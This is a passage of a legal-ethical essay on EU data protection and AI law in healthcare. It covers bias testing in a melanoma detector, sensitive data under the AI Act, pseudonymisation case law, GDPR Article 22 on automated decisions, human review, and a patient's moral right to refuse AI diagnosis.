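The hospital would not see a problem in the overall result either. If the program had found only 21 of the 30 melanomas on dark skin, its sensitivity there would be 70%, but the combined figure would still be 89%. About 110 more cases from dark-skinned patients would cut the margin of error for that group to 5 percentage points, while another 10,000 from light-skinned patients would not help. Adding similar cases from dark-skinned patients to the training set would also give the model more to learn from.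 The hospital could therefore serve both data minimisation and fairness by using a few more records from dark-skinned patients and many fewer from light-skinned patients.

More data cannot correct wrong labels. Suppose the hospital labels every mole that nobody biopsied as harmless, and its doctors overlook one in five melanomas on dark skin. A model that matched the hospital's labels perfectly would score 100% and still miss a fifth of those melanomas. Testing it on 1,000 such cases instead of 30 would make the hospital more confident in the score without making the score more accurate.

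The PANELFIT guidance describes a real case of this kind, from a study by Obermeyer and colleagues. An American algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the health system spent less. When the researchers made it predict chronic illnesses instead, without adding any patients to the data, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17% to 46%.

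Using a system in a new setting causes a different problem. Dermatologists use good cameras to photograph moles that already look suspicious. A family doctor with a phone sees many more harmless moles, in worse light, so the hospital's test results may not hold in the family doctor's practice, however large the hospital's image archive is.

### Testing after the sale

De Miguel Beriain suggests that validation might be made compulsory both before and after a system reaches the market. He compares this to testing a new drug on a small scale, with a single hospital trying the system first and others adopting it once it has proved safe and effective. Regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test products under a regulator's supervision, would allow systematic evaluation in real healthcare settings. He also wants evaluation agencies and ethics committees to be more active, and outsiders, including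 civil society groups, to be able to test systems in secure environments.

Manufacturers already have to monitor medical devices after sale, and the AI Act adds a similar duty for high-risk systems. The article's complaint is therefore best read as saying that the rules don't go far enough. Lazcoz and de Miguel Beriain find the focus on the stages before sale "rather weak". A manufacturer that checks its own product has little reason to look hard for a flaw that affects a small group of patients. Giving outsiders access would address this better than adding another duty for the manufacturer.

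The trial in a single hospital would show whether staff misread the output or the cameras are too poor, but it is a weaker remedy for bias. A hospital that sees three melanomas a year on dark skin would need ten years to collect 30. Detecting unequal performance takes results from many hospitals, along with each patient's skin type, so testing still requires sensitive data.

The study and the article agree that bias can enter at any stage and that AI is worth keeping. De Miguel Beriain says in the press notice that eliminating bias is "almost impossible", and *Biases in AI* (2025), a review by Bjørn Hofmann, also treats some of the ethical problems as inevitable. In 2022 De Miguel Beriain and his co-authors put prevention and certified datasets among their main options and called control before release crucial, but by 2025 he and Lazcoz thought EU policy relied too much on the pre-release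 phase. The positions are compatible. The earlier optimism is justified only if the later demands are met, because an AI system's flaws can be corrected only if someone with access to it keeps looking for them.

### Sensitive data for correcting bias

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, directly addresses the hospital's problem with skin type. Skin type in a medical record is health data and may also reveal ethnic origin. The article allows providers of high-risk AI systems, which include most diagnostic software, to process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must restrict reuse, apply strong security such as pseudonymisation, control access and record its reasons. It may not give other parties access to the data, and it must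 delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The GDPR still applies, so the provider also needs a legal basis under its Article 6.

This protects patients' privacy, but it leaves the provider to check its own system. A patients' association that suspected the melanoma detector of failing on dark skin could not request the provider's test data under Article 10(5) and would need another route, such as a permit under the European Health Data Space. Lazcoz and de Miguel Beriain make the related point that the remedies in the two laws may have very different effects on privacy and on discrimination. In the press notice, de Miguel Beriain says both carefully limit where and how data are processed, but are less ambitious about who may verify the results.

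In its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission moved this permission to a new Article 4a, extended it to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and lowered the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The Parliament and the Council restored the strict test during the negotiations that led to the 2026 law. Extending the permission could help a hospital that buys a detector and wants to check it on its own patients.

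### When do data stop being personal?

These limits would not apply to the hospital if its photographs were anonymous. In the PANELFIT guidance, De Miguel Beriain sets a strict standard for anonymity. He writes that training data usually remain personal even without names or contact details, because a customer might find her own record by supplying a list of her recent purchases. He considers it almost impossible to anonymise genomic data. He is less careful in the X-ray example, where he offers pseudonymisation as a way to meet Article 89's requirement for data that no longer identify anyone, even though a hospital with the key can still identify its patients.

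The case is harder when a company receives the coded photographs without the key. On the stricter view, which the EDPB took in its January 2025 guidelines on pseudonymisation, the data remain personal even if someone else holds the key. On the looser view, whether they are personal depends on whether the company itself can reasonably identify the people concerned.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on when pseudonymised data count as personal data in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent some to the consultancy Deloitte, labelled with codes but without the key linking the codes to people. The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them, because coding can, depending on the circumstances, prevent a recipient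 from identifying people. But it judged the Board's duty to inform people from the Board's own position when it collected the comments. The Board therefore had to name Deloitte as a recipient even if the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands.

Under the judgment, the hospital must treat the mole photographs as personal data and tell patients about any company it plans to send the photographs to. The company may fall outside the GDPR if it has no reasonable means of identifying anyone, which is harder to show for a photograph that includes a tattoo than for a close-up of a mole. The EDPB's 2026 guidelines on anonymisation must be read in light of this judgment, because the authorities must follow the Court's interpretation and the Court is not bound by their guidelines.

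The Digital Omnibus, as the Commission proposed it, would write the looser view into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would be personal for an organisation only if it could identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. A later recipient's ability to identify the person would not by itself make the information personal for that organisation. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that this went further than the Court had. The rule on later recipients is the clearest example, since the Court had said that data can count as personal when a holder passes them to someone with the means to identify people.

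A looser definition would make it easier for the company to gather photographs of dark skin from many hospitals, but it would also weaken a protection that De Miguel Beriain and his co-authors relied on in their 2022 study. They wanted to use the GDPR's principle of fairness against biases that discrimination law does not cover, such as higher prices for people in the countryside, and they noted that it applies only to personal data. If the photographs were not personal data in the company's hands, patients could not invoke that principle against the company and would depend on discrimination law and the AI Act's rules on data quality.

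## Can a patient refuse a decision made by a machine?

Article 22 of the GDPR protects a patient when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects her. Most medical AI only advises a doctor, so a patient who does not want a program to read her scan usually has to look to health law or ethics. De Miguel Beriain's guidance for developers explains Article 22, and in 2020 he defended a limited moral right to refuse AI in diagnosis.

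### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

Suppose our hospital uses a program to sort referrals from family doctors. The program reads the letter and the photograph of the mole. If it rates the risk as low, it refuses an appointment, and nobody checks the refusal.

Paragraph 1 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision of this kind. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice identified three conditions that must all be met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Denying someone a benefit that the law grants is a legal effect. PANELFIT's *Right not to be Subject to Automated Decision-Making*, an unsigned page of the project's guidelines, explains that other effects count if they are long-lasting or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Losing a dermatology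 appointment could delay melanoma treatment, so the refusals meet all three conditions.

In AI guidance written with colleagues, de Miguel Beriain writes that the right in Article 22 "in general, refers to commercial purposes", and contrasts it with police work. A separate directive does cover the police, but Article 22 is not limited to commercial purposes and also applies to public hospitals.

The three exceptions in paragraph 2 are contract, authorisation by law and explicit consent. A private clinic might argue that it needs the automated decision for its contract with the patient, but a public hospital often has no such contract. A law that authorises the decision must also protect the people concerned.

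Paragraph 3 sets minimum safeguards for decisions based on a contract or consent. The patient must be able to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The paragraph does not cover decisions authorised by law, but the CJEU held that the authorising law must provide at least the same safeguards.

The patient can also ask why the program refused her. De Miguel Beriain noted in the guidance that scholars disagreed about how much a controller had to explain, and warned that poor explanations lead people to challenge decisions unnecessarily. The Court answered much of the question in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, when it held that people have a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. A company that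 claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

Paragraph 4 is stricter for health data, allowing automated decisions only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest based in law. Article 9(2)(h), the exception that hospitals normally rely on for diagnosis and care, is not enough. Our hospital therefore needs either each patient's explicit consent or a specific law before it can let the program refuse referrals.

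De Miguel Beriain states this limit more loosely. He cites Article 9(2)(a) instead of Article 22(4) and writes that automated decisions using sensitive data require explicit consent, "or if there is legal basis for the mentioned processing". A hospital has a legal basis for using health data in diagnosis, so its managers could conclude from this sentence that the referral program was lawful. He also asks for appropriate safeguards, as Article 22(4) does, and does not argue for a wider exception. His summary therefore looks imprecise, and a hospital should follow Article 22(4) instead.

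### A ban or a right to object?

The words "shall have the right not to be subject to a decision" can be read in two ways. Either the hospital may not use the program unless an exception applies, or it may use the program until a patient objects.

Suppose the program refuses 4,000 referrals a year and 20 patients object. If Article 22 is a ban, the hospital needs an exception for all 4,000 before it switches the program on, and the authority can fine it even if nobody is harmed. If it is a right that patients must invoke, the hospital only has to arrange human decisions for the 20. The other 3,980 get no human decision, including any who never knew a program had refused them.

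Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, say the majority view is that the article is a ban, but argue that it is a right. One Austrian and two Dutch courts had already treated it as a ban, without explaining why. Supporters of the ban point out that the European Parliament's draft contained a right to "object" to profiling, a verb missing from the final text. They also cite Recital 71, under which automated decisions "should be allowed" in the three excepted cases, which implies that other cases are forbidden. However, the article uses the word "right" and belongs to the chapter on the rights of data subjects. Thouvenin and colleagues add that the rule's purpose and its connection with the AI Act, then still a proposal, favour a right.

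The Court settled the matter in the SCHUFA judgment by calling Article 22(1) a "prohibition in principle" and holding that it can be breached even if no one invokes the right. The hospital therefore needs its exception to apply from the start.

De Miguel Beriain's section of the guidance, which predates the judgment, supports both readings. He writes that the GDPR "does not prevent any form of profiling and/or automated decision-making" and only gives people a qualified right to be informed and a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. He also tells controllers to avoid tools that make automated decisions "unavoidable", which suggests that a patient should be able to opt out. But he quotes the Article 29 Working Party's advice that a controller without consent, a contract or a law to rely on "should not proceed". If Article 22 were only a right to object, the controller could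 proceed until somebody objected.

These passages are consistent if the first means only that the GDPR allows some automated decisions, which is true on either reading because of the exceptions. They conflict if he means that there is no ban at all. He does not discuss the dispute, so his position on it is unclear. A hospital that followed the advice not to proceed would have acted in line with the later judgment.

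The Digital Omnibus, as the Commission proposed it, would remove the reference to a right from Article 22. A decision with serious effects that rests solely on automated processing would have to meet one of the three conditions that now serve as exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents the Austrian Chamber of Labour in Brussels, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, both criticise this as a move away from a general ban. Their criticism is overstated, because the new wording would still forbid such decisions in all other cases. It would even remove the best textual argument for the view that people must invoke Article 22 themselves.

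The proposed change to the contract exception matters more. It would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. An online lender would benefit, but a hospital would gain little, because the Commission's text keeps the separate limit on health data. The change may not be adopted. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text in the Council that appeared to drop it. For now, the GDPR's original wording applies.

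### When a doctor signs off

Because of the SCHUFA judgment, Article 22 might still apply to the hospital even if a doctor approved each refusal.

A woman whom the Court called OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the decisions. The Court disagreed because a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so calculating the score was already a decision under Article 22. Otherwise the applicant could not have learned how the decision was made, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA had calculated it.

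The same reasoning could apply to a company that calculates the risk of melanoma for our hospital, if the hospital's doctors almost always follow the result. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, Hamburg's data protection authority compared SCHUFA's scores with AI systems that prepare decisions for people to make. But a dermatologist who regularly disagrees with the program is not in the same position as the banks that used SCHUFA's scores. If the hospital runs the program itself, it cannot claim that another organisation holds the explanation, so one of the Court's reasons for a broad reading is weaker.

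The most detailed application to medicine is van Kolfschooten's *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (2024). She finds that the Court interpreted "decision" broadly but did little to clarify how much human involvement is enough. For tools that assist a doctor, such as a program that classifies skin lesions, she thinks the answer depends on how much weight the doctor gives the output in each case. She also describes systems that show a doctor only the borderline images and classify the rest without review. A patient whose image no doctor has seen has a much stronger claim under Article 22 than one whose dermatologist looked at both the mole and the program's score.

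De Miguel Beriain's measures for human review are meant to give the doctor a real role in the decision. They include a clear interface, training, authority to override the program and a record of each decision. In the referral program, the interface should show the doctor the photograph and the letter so that she can form her own opinion, and her training should cover where the program tends to fail. He also asks for incentives to override the program. Without them, a doctor whose manager expects 60 reviews an hour would have the authority to override it but no incentive to do so.

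Patients must also be able to reach a reviewer easily. If the hospital announces the refusal on a website, it should explain there how to contact a staff member who can intervene.

There is some evidence that interfaces and training will not be enough. Van Kolfschooten cites a study of mammogram readings in which radiologists at every level of experience were prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion too readily. In another study, by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians found it very difficult to recognise systematically biased models, even with image-based explanations. Van Kolfschooten accepts that good training and realistic user testing can reduce the problem.

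Records may therefore be the most useful of these measures, if the hospital also records what the reviewers do. If doctors overturn only two of 4,000 refusals, the program may be excellent or the doctors may be approving whatever it proposes. The hospital could find out which by asking dermatologists to assess a random sample of the cases without seeing the program's answers.

Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, would make this sort of checking one of the controller's duties. They distinguish between a person who takes part in each decision and one who steps in at the patient's request after an automated decision. Patients have no right to information about the person who takes part in each decision, so they can hardly complain if that person does the job badly. Lazcoz and de Hert therefore treat human intervention mainly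 as a matter of accountability. The controller should use its data protection impact assessment to plan the intervention, keep evaluating it while the system is in use, and be able to prove that it is meaningful.

They call Article 22 an "unenforceable" second-class right, though their own paper includes an example of its enforcement. In 2021 the Italian authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because it had not given its riders the safeguards in Article 22(3). Riders can see that an app has cut their shifts, but a patient may never learn that a doctor took three seconds to approve the decision to turn her down. An organisational duty would help her more than a right she doesn't know she can use, but only if someone outside the hospital checks the assessment.

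Lazcoz Moratinos (2026), in *Sistemas de inteligencia artificial en la asistencia sanitaria*, applies the idea to clinical practice. The clinician needs the authority and competence to change the system's results, must not apply them routinely, and should help the hospital comply with the law and show that it does. He finds that data protection and medical device law together do not guarantee human oversight throughout a system's life, and looks to the AI Act to connect the developer's duties with the hospital's.

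### Is Article 22 enough for patients?

De Miguel Beriain had reached a similar conclusion in a 2020 article with the biochemist Begoña Sanz and Lazcoz. They argued that machine learning was turning the doctor-patient relationship into a "physician-computer-patient relationship" and that, if used badly, it could seriously weaken informed consent and expose patients to discrimination. They considered the traditional principles of medical law insufficient and Article 22 "adequate but not sufficient", and called for further regulation and new professionals called Health Information Counsellors.

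Amelia Fiske, Alena Buyx and Barbara Prainsack had proposed such a profession in 2019. Their counsellors would understand statistics, data quality and some clinical medicine, and would help patients and doctors interpret health data. In our hospital, a counsellor could explain to a patient what a 12% risk of melanoma means and how reliable that figure is for someone with her skin type. This would help most when Article 22 does not apply because a doctor makes the decision, but the doctor lacks the time or knowledge to explain the program's part in it. But a counsellor employed by the hospital might be reluctant to advise patients against using its software.

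Van Kolfschooten wants courts and authorities to interpret the existing article in the light of patients' rights to autonomy, medical confidentiality and physical integrity, and hopes this will eventually lead to a specific EU right for patients. She does not want a blanket ban on automated medical decisions. She acknowledges that the safeguards can do little once a robot has made an incision or an insulin pump has delivered the wrong dose. She also stresses that the GDPR gives nobody a right to a human decision instead of an automated one.

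That last point is true where a law authorises the automated decision, since the patient can then only ask for a human to intervene. It is less convincing where the hospital relies on explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, and it is not free if a patient who refuses loses her chance of an appointment. Such a hospital therefore has to offer another way of deciding, usually by a person.

### A moral right to refuse

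None of this helps a patient whose doctor uses AI but makes the decision herself. In 2020 the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning altogether. Their reasons were the doctor's role in helping patients form preferences and act on them, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and rational concerns about how AI will affect society once health care depends on it.

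De Miguel Beriain replied in the same journal that he accepted their conclusion but not all their reasoning. If the right depends on the patient having a rational interest in refusing, someone must judge whether her ideology or religion is rational. He preferred to base the right on social pluralism and individual autonomy. Hospitals respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion without assessing the theology behind it, and his argument supports treating a refusal of AI the same way.

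Ploug and Holm could answer that good reasons may justify a general right even if they don't apply to everyone who holds it. The secret ballot protects voters from intimidation, for example, but nobody has to prove that they feel intimidated to use it. However, De Miguel Beriain's basis for the right, the patient's autonomy, is more durable. If AI systems became fair and easy to understand, one of Ploug and Holm's main reasons would disappear, but autonomy would matter as much as before.

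This moral right is separate from Article 22, and health law supports it only in part. Discussing British practice, *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* notes that patients can refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. It is less clear that they can stop a laboratory from analysing their tissue samples with AI, because professionals traditionally decide how to process samples. A patient who refuses an AI reading still wants a reading, so she is asking the hospital to provide an alternative. This explains why de Miguel Beriain limits the right more than one would limit a simple refusal of treatment.

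He sets three limits. The right gives way if it conflicts with the doctor's duty not to cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment, if it costs too much to implement, or if it deprives other patients of adequate care.

Suppose a woman has been coughing up blood and needs a CT scan of her lungs. She agrees to the scan but wants a radiologist to read it without AI, which takes 15 minutes longer. If the radiologist is about as accurate without the AI, the extra time is affordable and nobody else has to wait, then none of the limits on refusal applies and she does not have to give a reason.

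Suppose the radiologist finds 90 out of 100 tumours alone and 95 with AI. Refusing the AI makes him more likely to miss a cancer, but this can hardly justify overriding the patient's refusal, since she may refuse the whole scan, which is far more dangerous. The first limit makes more sense if her request would require the doctor to harm her, such as by giving her a second dose of radiation to obtain a detail that software could have extracted from the first scan. It would also apply if the scan were useless without software because the doctor needed a measurement that nobody can make by eye. He could then decline to scan her.

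Cost is harder to judge for one patient. Fifteen minutes of a radiologist's time is affordable, but if 2,000 of the hospital's 10,000 scan patients made the same request, the hospital would need 500 extra hours a year. De Miguel Beriain's limit concerns the cost of implementing the right, so the 500 hours seem to be the relevant figure. If so, whether this woman can refuse depends partly on how many other patients do. Charging her for the extra time would cover the hospital's cost, but then only patients who could afford the fee could refuse.

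The third limit is clearest at night, when the only radiologist on duty has to read a stroke patient's scan first. If the woman is stable, she can wait until morning, so the limit may only delay the human reading she wants. If she is bleeding heavily, she may have to choose between the AI reading and treatment without any reading.

A hospital can bring about the second and third limits through its own choices. If it stops employing radiologists who can work without AI, or if their skills fade through lack of practice, as van Kolfschooten fears, an unaided reading becomes slow and expensive. The hospital could then refuse almost every request for one because of the cost. For the right to last, hospitals would have to be required to keep enough people who can read scans without AI.
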